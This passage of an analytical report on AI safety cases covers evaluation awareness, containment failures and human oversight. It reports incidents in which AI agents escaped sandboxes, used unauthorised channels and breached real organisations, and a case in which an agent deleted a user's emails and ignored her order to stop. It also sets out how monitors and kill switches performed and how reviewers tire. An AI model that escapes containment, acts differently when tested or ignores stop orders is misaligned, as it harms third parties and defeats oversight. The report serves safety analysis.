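The rate of misbehaviour in use is (1 − *s*)/(1 − *r*) times the rate in tests. If the model recognises 95% of tests (*r* = 0.95) and mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests (*s* = 0.05), this factor is 19. A developer who runs 3,000 independent tests without seeing any misbehaviour can say with 95% confidence that the rate in tests is below about 1 in 1,000, but the rate in use could still be as high as about 1 in 50. If the model recognises every test, no number of clean results can show that the rate in use is low.

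More tests of the same kind don't solve the problem, because whatever reveals one as a test probably reveals the others. The developer needs an estimate of *r*, which is hard to measure because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. DeepMind's situational awareness tests don't provide one, because they mostly measure whether a model will edit a configuration file. In March 2026, METR recommended deeper investigation of evaluation awareness and of misaligned reasoning that a model disguises. In August, Anthropic still listed the prevalence of evaluation awareness as a source of doubt. Until a developer can support a value for *r*, a cautious safety case should show how the conclusion changes if *r* is high.

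Records of real use avoid part of the problem. METR wrote that it would have been less confident about Claude Opus 4.6 if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Such a record is good evidence against frequent, obvious misbehaviour, but much weaker evidence that a model isn't waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave. It is also unavailable before the first release.

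The lack of known incidents also depends on how hard people look. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic found it only in August, after a first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. It happened in a test rather than in public use, so it doesn't contradict METR's statement, but neither METR nor Anthropic knew about it when they assessed the model's risk in February and March. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious, although it used Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged.

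In all four incidents, the test's instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet, and it broke into the systems of real organisations. Developers usually worry that a model will behave well because it recognises a test. These incidents show a different problem, in which a model acts on real systems after being told that it can't reach them. A safety case that relies on such tests therefore also needs the assumption that the test environment is actually isolated, whatever the model has been told.

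## What should a safety case say about the environment?

A safety case may rely on other facts about a system's surroundings besides its isolation. The law firm's safety case also depends on the company that supplies its model, the server that delivers its email and the lawyers who read its drafts. These are all part of the environment, which is everything outside the assured system that affects it or is affected by it. Nobody can describe all of that, and most of it doesn't matter. A reviewer needs to know where the system ends and which facts about the environment the argument would fail without.

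### Where the system ends

In their August paper about the fictional company RobotCorp, Barrett and colleagues ask safety case authors to state what is inside the assured boundary, what is environment and what is out of scope. Authors have to argue for everything inside the boundary, but they rely on the environment without assuring it. The table shows the paper's division for RobotCorp's coding agent next to one the law firm might write.

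| | RobotCorp | The law firm |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the boundary | The agent as RobotCorp has configured it; checks on the code it writes; changes to the robots that limit the damage from bad code; monitoring for attacks on other company systems | The assistant with its instructions and permissions; the labelling program; the filter |
| Environment | The base model as Google supplies it; the internet; RobotCorp's corporate functions; laws and regulators; the person who decides on deployment | The base model; the mail server; clients and opponents; the lawyers |
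| Out of scope | Deliberate misuse by people; honest mistakes by the agent; full assurance of RobotCorp's cybersecurity | Theft of files by staff; the quality of the legal advice |

RobotCorp's agent runs on Google's Gemini 2.5. The paper treats that base model as part of the environment because RobotCorp can't control how Google trains it, even though the case is about scheming and any scheming would come from the base model. RobotCorp can choose the agent's permissions and test the result, so it assures only its own configured instance.

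In the formal proof notation *S* ∥ *E* ⊨ Φ, moving a component from the system *S* to the environment *E* leaves the same runs to check, because the two operate together either way. The boundary only determines who must provide evidence about the component. Anything RobotCorp needs from the base model becomes an assumption, such as that the model Google serves in the tenth week is the one RobotCorp tested in the first. If Google wrote a safety case for the same model, the model would be inside that case's boundary.

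"Out of scope" is ambiguous. It can mean that the claim doesn't cover something, or that the claim covers it but another document has to supply the argument. RobotCorp's top claim is that the probability of the agent causing unacceptable harm over three months is less than 1 in 10,000. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. Barrett and colleagues divide this allowance between human malice, mistakes by the agent and scheming:

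$$\frac{1}{20{,}000} + \frac{1}{40{,}000} + \frac{1}{40{,}000} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}.$$

The paper develops an argument only for scheming. It leaves malice and mistakes to separate safety cases, which it does not include, but both still count towards the total, so RobotCorp can't claim 1 in 10,000 until all three cases exist. The branch about harmful product code also uses up the whole share for scheming by claiming a probability below 1 in 40,000, which leaves nothing for an agent that attacks RobotCorp's own systems directly. The paper acknowledges that it has yet to set the allocations between those two branches.

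Separate safety cases can all miss a harm that has more than one cause. An agent might help a dishonest employee get at company data, which involves both a person's malice and the agent's conduct. Barrett and colleagues noticed that their case ignored this combination when they compared it with guidance on disloyal employees. Their rule assigns a scenario with several causes to the dominant one, but they haven't tested it on such mixtures. If the misuse case and the scheming case each assume that the other covers the dishonest employee, neither will cover him. The two WPA2 proofs left a gap of this kind. An entry under "out of scope" should therefore name the document that covers the item, or state that no document does.

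The boundary can also move while people are writing the case. RobotCorp first planned to deploy the model for general use, but the team could not make a case for that. They made more progress by restricting the agent to product development and widening the system to include the software development process and the robots' surroundings. They could then count physical limits on a robot's movements, which no code can override, as a safeguard. Without evidence for the new safeguards, though, the paper supports only a decision to fund more work. A developer that instead draws the boundary tightly around a well-tested model has less to prove, but leaves the difficult parts in the environment, which the case doesn't cover. The paper prompts reviewers to check whether a case becomes coherent only because its boundary was narrowed.

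RobotCorp's claim covers three months, but its definition of harm covers the whole life of any product the agent helped to make. The description of the environment must therefore also cover car factories and laboratories as they will be years after RobotCorp has replaced the agent.

### Operating domains

Companies that build automated vehicles state many of their assumptions about the environment as an operational design domain, or operating domain for short. Khlaaf describes it as the specific operating conditions for which a system is designed to behave properly. A driverless shuttle's operating domain might be a mapped district, dry roads, daylight and speeds below 40 kilometres an hour. The manufacturer makes no claims about how the shuttle behaves in snow, so it is important that the shuttle can detect when snow starts and stop safely.

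Khlaaf proposed in 2023 that developers of other AI systems should also define operating domains, using categories of conditions suited to AI. She objected that most algorithm assessments audited general properties without considering where people would use the system. She thought the lack of a defined domain had made the risk of general-purpose models intractable to evaluate, because these models have too many possible applications.

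A rough count supports her. Four kinds of weather, three of light, five of road and four levels of traffic make 240 combinations, and a test team could drive in all of them. Now suppose a general-purpose agent received requests in only 100 subjects, 50 languages and 20 file formats, and had 30 tools, each of which a customer could switch on or off. That would make 100 × 50 × 20 × 2³⁰ combinations, or about 100 trillion, before considering the content of the requests. Models have also gained many more tools since 2023.

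A developer can still make some claims about a general-purpose model. Clymer and colleagues' misuse case began with one kind of harm and one route to it, so it did not need a list of everything people might do with the assistant. But that method works only for harms that somebody has thought of, and the route to a harm often depends on what the model connects to.

A customer can usually write a better operating domain than the developer can, because a deployment has a purpose. The law firm might write this one:

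| Condition | How the firm would notice a breach | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant answers emails in English about existing cases | A check of the language or case number fails | A lawyer replies |
| The supplier runs the model version that the firm tested | The version number in a response changes | The assistant only proposes drafts until the firm repeats its tests |
| The assistant can reach the mail server, the document store and the supplier, and nothing else | An hourly test from the same machine reaches another address | The assistant stops |
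| It sends at most 500 replies a day | A counter reaches 500 | Further replies wait for a lawyer |

Software can check all four, because they concern access, version, volume and a few simple properties of the emails. The version check works only if the supplier changes the version number whenever it changes the model. The firm can't write a similar row for what the emails mean, because no tool can reliably detect whether an email contains an instruction aimed at the model. The firm has to cover such emails in its description of attackers.

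The analogy with driving is also limited because an AI agent may be able to change its own environment. A car can leave its operating domain by entering a snowstorm, but it can't cause the storm. An agent that can run code may be able to create accounts, install programs or open a connection that did not exist when it started. If the system's own actions could make a condition false, the author should move that condition inside the boundary and produce evidence that the system can't change it. At the law firm, this applies to the row about what the assistant can reach, but not to the one about the supplier's version.

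### Conditions of use that come with a component

RobotCorp couldn't reuse DeepMind's safety case, but suppliers in other industries write safety cases that their customers can reuse. Barrett and colleagues cite three standards that provide for this. ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, allows a supplier to develop a part as a "safety element out of context" before knowing which vehicle it will go into, and deliver it with assumptions of use. The railway standard EN 50129 has "safety application conditions" for the same purpose, and IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems in many industries, has a safety manual.

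A supplier might show that its brake controller applies the brakes within a tenth of a second, provided that the voltage stays within a certain range and the wheel sensors report 100 times a second. In the assume-guarantee notation ⟨*A*⟩ *M* ⟨*G*⟩, *A* is the voltage range and sensor rate, *M* is the controller, and *G* is the braking time. The supplier is responsible for showing that *G* holds when *A* does, and the carmaker is responsible for showing that its vehicle makes *A* true. If the carmaker can't show this, it has to choose another part or redo the safety analysis.

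Barrett and colleagues want frontier AI developers to deliver something similar, and report that developers currently don't. The document would state the conditions under which a claim about the model holds and what the customer must do to meet them. It would describe known failure modes and possible routes for attacks and scheming, so that customers don't have to discover these themselves. It would also include test results to help customers decide how capable an adversary to plan for. These results would apply only to an identified configuration, so customers would know when the results no longer applied.

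The conditions are probably easier to write than the guarantee. Google could require that an agent has no write access to the tests used to check its code, and a customer could verify this in an afternoon. The guarantee is harder because a general-purpose model, unlike a brake controller, has no fixed function to guarantee. The supplier and customer must also mean the same thing by harm. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case took "severe harm" to begin at $1 billion, so even a flawless version of that case would have given RobotCorp no assurance about a $20 million loss, which is twice its limit.

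### Three cases in which isolation failed

Developers have the most control over a model's environment during training and testing, when they choose the machines and the network. The most important condition is that the model can't reach the internet. In 2026, this condition turned out to be false in evaluations at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and then in an OpenAI training run.

**OpenAI's July evaluation.** OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity abilities of agents with reduced safeguards, and assumed that its restrictions kept them off the internet. But the agents' shared research infrastructure had weaknesses. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, which summarises OpenAI's investigation, the agents got around the restrictions, communicated through unauthorised channels and entered Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July.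 OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

OpenAI then stopped all frontier model jobs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. In August, it described restoring a more limited way to run code and then reviewing the jobs one by one. It also reduced standing privileges and removed shared services that might be vulnerable, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI redrew its network boundaries so that compromising one workload isn't enough to reach the internet.

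That last change helps only if no common mode failure can disable the remaining barriers together. In July, the shared infrastructure was the weak point. A safety case that counts barriers should therefore list what they have in common.

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring and replayed the recorded activity from July to see whether the new system would have caught it. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox (the restricted environment they were supposed to stay in) and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself and already knew what the monitoring had to detect.

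Anthropic had also assumed that its cybersecurity tests were isolated. Because of the configuration error, Claude had no barrier to get past. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that the evaluations behind the first three known incidents dated back to April. Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July, so the assumption had been false for months before the public knew.

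In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A much less disruptive precaution might have caught the original error. Before each test, a script could try to reach a harmless outside address from the test machine and cancel the test if it succeeded. This check can reveal a missing barrier, but it can't show that a capable agent will fail to get past an existing one. It would not have been enough for OpenAI in July, because its agents had to find a way around restrictions that did exist.

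**OpenAI's September training run.** *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the improvements OpenAI made after July were insufficient. On 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in an environment that OpenAI had thought had no internet access. *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* (The Straits Times) reports that the agent sent at least 20 queries to another company's chatbot, including "What is the capital of France". A configuration error in the network filtering caused the gap.

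This time OpenAI's own monitoring revealed the error. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began to look into it three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't. Staff were unsure whether they should stop it, and somebody did so by hand about two and a half hours later.

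Two assumptions were therefore false at once: that the agent had no route to the internet, and that an alert would end the run. The time for which an agent remains active outside its boundary has three parts:

$$t_{\text{active}} = t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{stop}}.$$

In September, detection took 15 minutes, and the decision and the stop together took about ten times as long. OpenAI had announced a stricter rule in August, under which staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical boundary was a false alarm. The rule applied to reinforcement learning with tools for all models above a certain capability, so it probably covered this run, which continued for about five times the 30-minute limit. A safety case that had cited the rule as a safeguard would have described only what OpenAI intended to happen.

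OpenAI paused training with tools for its most capable models and decided not to resume the run in question. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* that the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, after OpenAI had completed its investigation and strengthened its safeguards.

### What OpenAI now requires for training

During that pause, on 28 September, OpenAI published its guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful behaviour). Ideally, these documents would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each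 new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the guidelines' advice on containment. Developers should repeatedly attack their own sandboxes, research infrastructure and outer network boundary, using checkpoints (saved copies of a partly trained model) from frontier training runs, and close any gaps they find. They should do the same for every service the model could reach during training, such as a stored copy of web pages. Developers must first list those services, and that list is a good start on describing the environment. The guidelines also recommend storing transcripts where nobody can alter them, and an alert system that calls a member of staff and automatically pauses the run. The automatic pause failed to happen on 20 September.

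Testing a boundary with the developer's own models makes sense, because the adversary of concern is one of those models. But the result supports a claim about the current training run only under two assumptions. The first is that the model in training hasn't become much better at escaping since the checkpoint used in the test. If testers use a checkpoint from week three and training continues until week six, the safety case has to explain why three more weeks of training won't matter, or set a date for the next test. The second is that the model doing the testing tries its best. A scheming model would have a reason to leave a gap unreported, so human testers and planted weaknesses are useful checks. If the model misses a planted weakness, its failure to find others is weaker evidence that none exist.

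OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, reports three kinds of problem found by the testing agents' attacks: escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. These findings suggest that a developer who had only reviewed the design would have been too confident in it.

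By 18 November, OpenAI had made the lack of live internet access a general condition for training frontier models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) calls this the responsible approach given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. It describes sandboxes that limit the model's privileges, virtual machines that separate its work from the underlying computer, and network boundaries that cut off the entire cluster. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continuously try to reach the internet, escape, or contact agents they are meant to be isolated from.

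OpenAI does not treat this as proof of isolation. It writes that the Hugging Face incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone, and 凤凰网 reports that it admitted even several layers can't guarantee that a more capable model won't get through. In safety-case terms, "the model can't reach the internet" has changed from an assumption into a claim that needs evidence, with other safeguards in place in case it is false. The law firm should treat the list of servers that its assistant can reach the same way.

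One of those other safeguards is Control Room, which OpenAI introduced on 9 November. Each research job must register with it, and the software that runs the models checks that the job still has permission before producing any output. Once someone orders a job to stop, the model can produce output for at most another 35 seconds. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that all requests fail if Control Room goes down. An outage therefore interrupts the research rather than leaving it unprotected.

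The 35 seconds cover only *t*<sub>stop</sub>. If Control Room had existed in September and the monitor had triggered it immediately, the agent would have been active for under 16 minutes instead of more than two and a half hours. But if staff had still taken most of that time to decide, Control Room would have made little difference. CIOL also notes that a research process can continue after losing its authorisation, although it gets no further output from the model. A program that an agent had already started on another company's computer would presumably keep running too. A safety case should therefore claim only that Control Room stops the model, not that it stops the consequences of what the model has done.

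### Which stages the documents cover

A model's environment changes as it moves from training to use, and evidence about one stage may not apply to the next. During training, OpenAI relies mostly on sandboxing and monitoring because it can't yet be confident of the model's alignment. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that when OpenAI employees start using the model for practical work, they may give it access to the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. From then on, OpenAI depends more on alignment, controls built into the system and live monitoring. A thousand failed attempts to escape the training sandbox are no evidence about an agent whose user has deliberately given it internet access.

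OpenAI's published documents cover these stages unevenly. The September guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May, applies its risk process to models released outside the company and, in some cases, to internal use when the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. The July incident happened during an evaluation, which neither document clearly covers. Control Room closes part of this gap, because OpenAI requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent, including evaluations. How much this requirement achieves depends on what reviewers demand before they approve a case. If they accept a case copied from another job with only the name changed, its assumptions about the environment will be the first part to go out of date.

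### What outsiders have checked

Most of the evidence for these changes comes from OpenAI. METR examined the agents' behaviour in the July incident and published its own account in August 2026, but it could not cover the containment that OpenAI built afterwards. OpenAI has published no independent test of Control Room, as CIOL points out, nor has it disclosed how often it has used the system to stop a job or how many false alarms there were. OpenAI itself ran the replay of the July incident and the attacks on the new sandboxes.

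Outside opinions of the guidelines don't show whether OpenAI follows them. Zvi Mowshowitz was judging OpenAI's promises when he wrote, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, that full implementation would put the company far ahead of where it was, though he did not know whether it would be enough.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations that study AI models: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They will examine alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, with access that can include model checkpoints, source code and monitoring systems. Mowshowitz sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI assessing four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not elicit subversion, that models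 have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. These claims concern the model and its monitoring, and none states that the training environment is isolated.

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The arrangement also limits what Apollo can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for this merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

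## Why are human users and overseers hard to describe in advance?

Many safety cases rely on a person to notice a problem and act on it. In OpenAI's September incident, the alert reached staff quickly, but they were slow to stop the run. The law firm also relies on its lawyers to read the assistant's drafts before they go out, but its safety case does not yet address how carefully they read or whether they will still be as careful in six months.

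### One person, several roles

The same lawyer can appear in the firm's safety case in four ways.

| Role | What the case might assume about her | How this could be false |
|---|---|---|
| User | She gives the assistant only emails about existing cases | She pastes in a new client's contract to get a summary |
| Safeguard | She stops any draft with a confidential file attached | She approves the fortieth draft of the afternoon without opening the attachment |
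| Victim | She notices a leak of her client's files and reports it | The client finds out first |
| Attacker | She does not want to steal files | She is about to join a competitor |

When the same person is both a safeguard and a possible attacker, the two roles can call for conflicting design choices. As a safeguard, she needs the authority to release a draft that the filter has blocked by mistake, but if she is an attacker, that authority lets her send out any file she likes. Each step of the argument that mentions her should therefore specify which role it relies on, and the description of attackers should include her possible misuse of the system.

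*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an incident in which an AI safety researcher was the user, the victim and the only safeguard. She told an agent to "confirm before acting", but no software enforced this instruction. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming and did not stop when she told it to.

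The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case could not tell whether it covered misuse or honest mistakes by staff. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* also describes how staff could contribute to harm without intending to. They come to rely too much on a model, the company's defences weaken, and a later model exploits the weakness. A safety case that lists employees only as overseers would leave out this risk.

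### Why a trial may not describe users later

People check a system less when they trust it, often for good reasons, whereas a valve sticks about as often whether or not its operators trust it. Suppose a lawyer takes five minutes to read each draft from an AI assistant, and one draft in 1,000 contains a confidential file. She has to read for about 83 hours, on average, to find one bad draft. If the supplier improves the model so that only one draft in 10,000 is bad, that rises to about 833 hours, or roughly five months of full-time work. As the assistant improves, she has less reason to read closely. Lawyers in a trial before deployment don't yet know how reliable the assistant is, so they may read more closely than they will later.

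The workload also changes. The firm's operating domain allows 500 replies a day. At five minutes each, reading them would take almost 42 hours a day, enough to occupy more than five lawyers full-time. If the trial involved one lawyer and 20 drafts a day, its results are weak evidence of what she will do with 500.

In the notation *S* ∥ *E* ⊨ Φ, the lawyers are part of the environment *E*. The formula allows *E* to react to the system *S*, but whoever writes the safety case has to describe that reaction and can't learn it from data collected before *S* was introduced.

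### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Aircraft manufacturers have long had to make assumptions about people. Boeing tested its assumptions about 737 MAX pilots in a simulator, but those assumptions proved false in flight.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. When the reading from just one sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down. If the pilots corrected the movement but the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

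Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018 and killed all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 and killed all 157. On both flights, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which took part in the investigations, examined how Boeing had assessed this hazard. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published in September 2019, lists four assumptions that Boeing had made:

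- Pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement and could counter it by using the controls normally, without a special procedure.
- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls.
- Trained crews would follow the procedures they had memorised.

Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they agreed with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. Based on them, Boeing classified unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", a less severe category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The classification determined how strict the safety requirements for MCAS would be.

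Boeing tested pilots in an engineering simulator by moving the stabilizer as far and as fast as MCAS could. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column get heavier and saw the nose drop. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to study the pilots' response whatever caused the movement, so it didn't simulate a faulty sensor.

On the real flights, the faulty sensor triggered MCAS and also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. The Lion Air crew countered a long series of nose-down movements, more than 20 of them in the last six minutes, but did not fully counter the final few. The Ethiopian crew appear to have switched off the electric trim, as the procedure for a runaway stabilizer requires, but the aircraft was already out of trim, so they had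 to keep pulling on the column. The flight data suggest that the trim was on again about half a minute before impact, and MCAS then pushed the nose down once more.

A different Lion Air crew had faced the same fault on the first aircraft's previous flight. The captain switched off the trim, turned it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off for good, and the crew landed safely. The NTSB found that the three crews had responded differently and that none had responded as Boeing assumed.

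The simulator test was probably good evidence about pilots who face an unwanted stabilizer movement and nothing else. But one sensor fault created the hazard and also gave the pilots several other problems to work out. This was a common mode failure, and the pilots were one of the safeguards it affected. Leaving out the sensor fault made sense only if it couldn't affect how pilots reacted, and neither the safety assessment nor the test examined that assumption.

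The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert a failure might set off, and limit the harm when pilots react in unexpected ways. Its findings were preliminary, and its chairman stressed that the report did not analyse the pilots' actions. The NTSB also cited a 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry, which found no method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. The NTSB thought better methods probably existed by 2019, but manufacturers did not have to use them.

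The law firm could easily repeat Boeing's mistake by slipping one bad draft into a lawyer's queue on a quiet morning and recording that she caught it. An attacker who can make the assistant strip a label may also be able to make it add a note explaining why the attachment is harmless, and the test would not have included that note.

### How often people approve an agent's requests

The best data on human approval come from coding agents, which ask permission before they run commands or change files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of the company's coding agent accept 93% of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gave a figure of 97% in August. These high rates don't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if only one in 100 were dangerous.

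To measure attention, researchers have to show people requests that the researchers already know are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

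Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing manual approval with the classifier as the default, so they warrant some caution. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, and people protecting their own files might do better. Even so, the decline within a session matters for anyone planning a trial. If a reviewer refused 17% of dangerous requests among the first 50 in a day and 5% after that, a short trial would give a rate of 17%, while the average over 500 requests would be 6.2%. An adversary who could choose when to act would wait until the rate had dropped to 5%.

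Users can also turn off permission requests altogether. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions with its coding agent start in a mode that skips them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 105 of 290 reported mishaps partly to problems with user review. In 80 of them, the agent's actions went through without individual approval, and in 31 the request did not show what the command would do to the user's files; some reports had both problems. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped review when they were short of time. A long record of approvals therefore doesn't show that users trusted the agent or wanted what it did.

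Better requests seem to help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies actions that look harmless on their own. In its example, a user lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into report.csv and asks to send the file to the auditor, an approved recipient. Nothing in the request shows that the file contains raw rows. In the study, 80 volunteers each used one of four interfaces to make 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

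| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The action, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around what the action would cause | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

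Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from organising it might be due to chance. Half of the requests were unsafe, far more than a real user would see, so these reviewers had good reason to stay alert. Even with the best interface, they approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

Asking users for approval less often may not help. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed every action individually blocked about 60% of those seven. In a second group, a model reviewed the actions first and referred all seven to the participants, who blocked 54%. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for matters such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of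 140 rules, saw far fewer requests than the first group, and blocked only about 40% of the seven actions. When the system asked them about one of the seven, they approved it two times in three.

Participants in all three groups still felt well in control, so a user survey would not have revealed the difference. Some of these approvals may not have been errors, because a traveller could reasonably be glad that an agent had called the airport. Yan also added participants to the third group after the initial random assignment, which slightly weakens the comparison.

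### How reviewers change over months

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. The data covered 11,429 reviews over seven months. Reviewers approved the code in 27.9% of the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% of the latest tenth. Their comments on specific lines fell from an average of 1.01 per review to 0.79. Reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less.

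Declining scrutiny is a likelier explanation for the rise in approvals than better agents, though Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality and can't rule out that the agents improved. Approvals tracked each reviewer's experience much more closely than the calendar date, and the proposed changes did not get smaller. Reviewers had not simply become more lenient, since approval of code written by people in the same projects fell over the same period. The median time from submission to review also rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, probably because the code waited longer in a queue. The study shows a change in reviewers' behaviour, but not that they missed more errors.

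Experience can make people passive, but it also changes how they oversee an agent. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, an Anthropic study of millions of interactions found that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often. They seem to move from checking each action to watching for anything unusual. A safety case that assumed step-by-step approval would be wrong about these users, even if they oversee the agent well. Interrupting also can't undo an action that takes effect immediately, such as sending an email.

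### When the system can argue its case

An AI system can also try to talk its overseer into a decision. In June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues from the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and other institutions published *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the largest comparison so far of AI and expert human persuaders. They ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI system or a person, without being told which, and then rated it again.

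The AI systems moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. They also beat 56 elite debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Practising against the AI did not significantly improve the debaters' results. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised donations by 21 pence on average and the canvassers by 7 pence.

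The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of the debaters' messages, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were hardly any more likely to suspect a persuader whose claims were less accurate.

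When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations had disappeared. This is reassuring about elections but less reassuring about overseers approving an agent's actions, because the agent needs their agreement only briefly.

The experiments do not show how often an AI system could talk a trained reviewer into approving something harmful, because the participants were volunteers with little at stake and the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade them. The results are still a good reason for a safety case not to assume that reviewers will resist.

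They do suggest showing the reviewer what the agent did without its explanation, as a precaution. Anthropic's automated classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's commentary, so that the agent can't argue it into a bad decision. Hossain and colleagues likewise took the facts on their approval screen from recorded events. Limiting the length of an agent's messages might also help, although nobody has tested this with approvals.

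### Three ways to write the assumption

An author can state an assumption about a person as a fixed rule, as a probability with a range, or as a worst case in which the person does anything the system permits. Suppose each year ten drafts with a confidential file attached get past the firm's filter and reach a lawyer. If she catches a share *c* of them, the expected number of leaks per year is 10(1 − *c*).

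| Form | Wording at the law firm | Value of *c* | Leaks per year | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | The lawyer stops every draft with a confidential file | 1 | 0 | A single lapse makes it false |
| Probability with a range | The lawyer stops between 31% and 50% of such drafts | 0.31 to 0.50 | 5 to 6.9 | The firm has to keep measuring |
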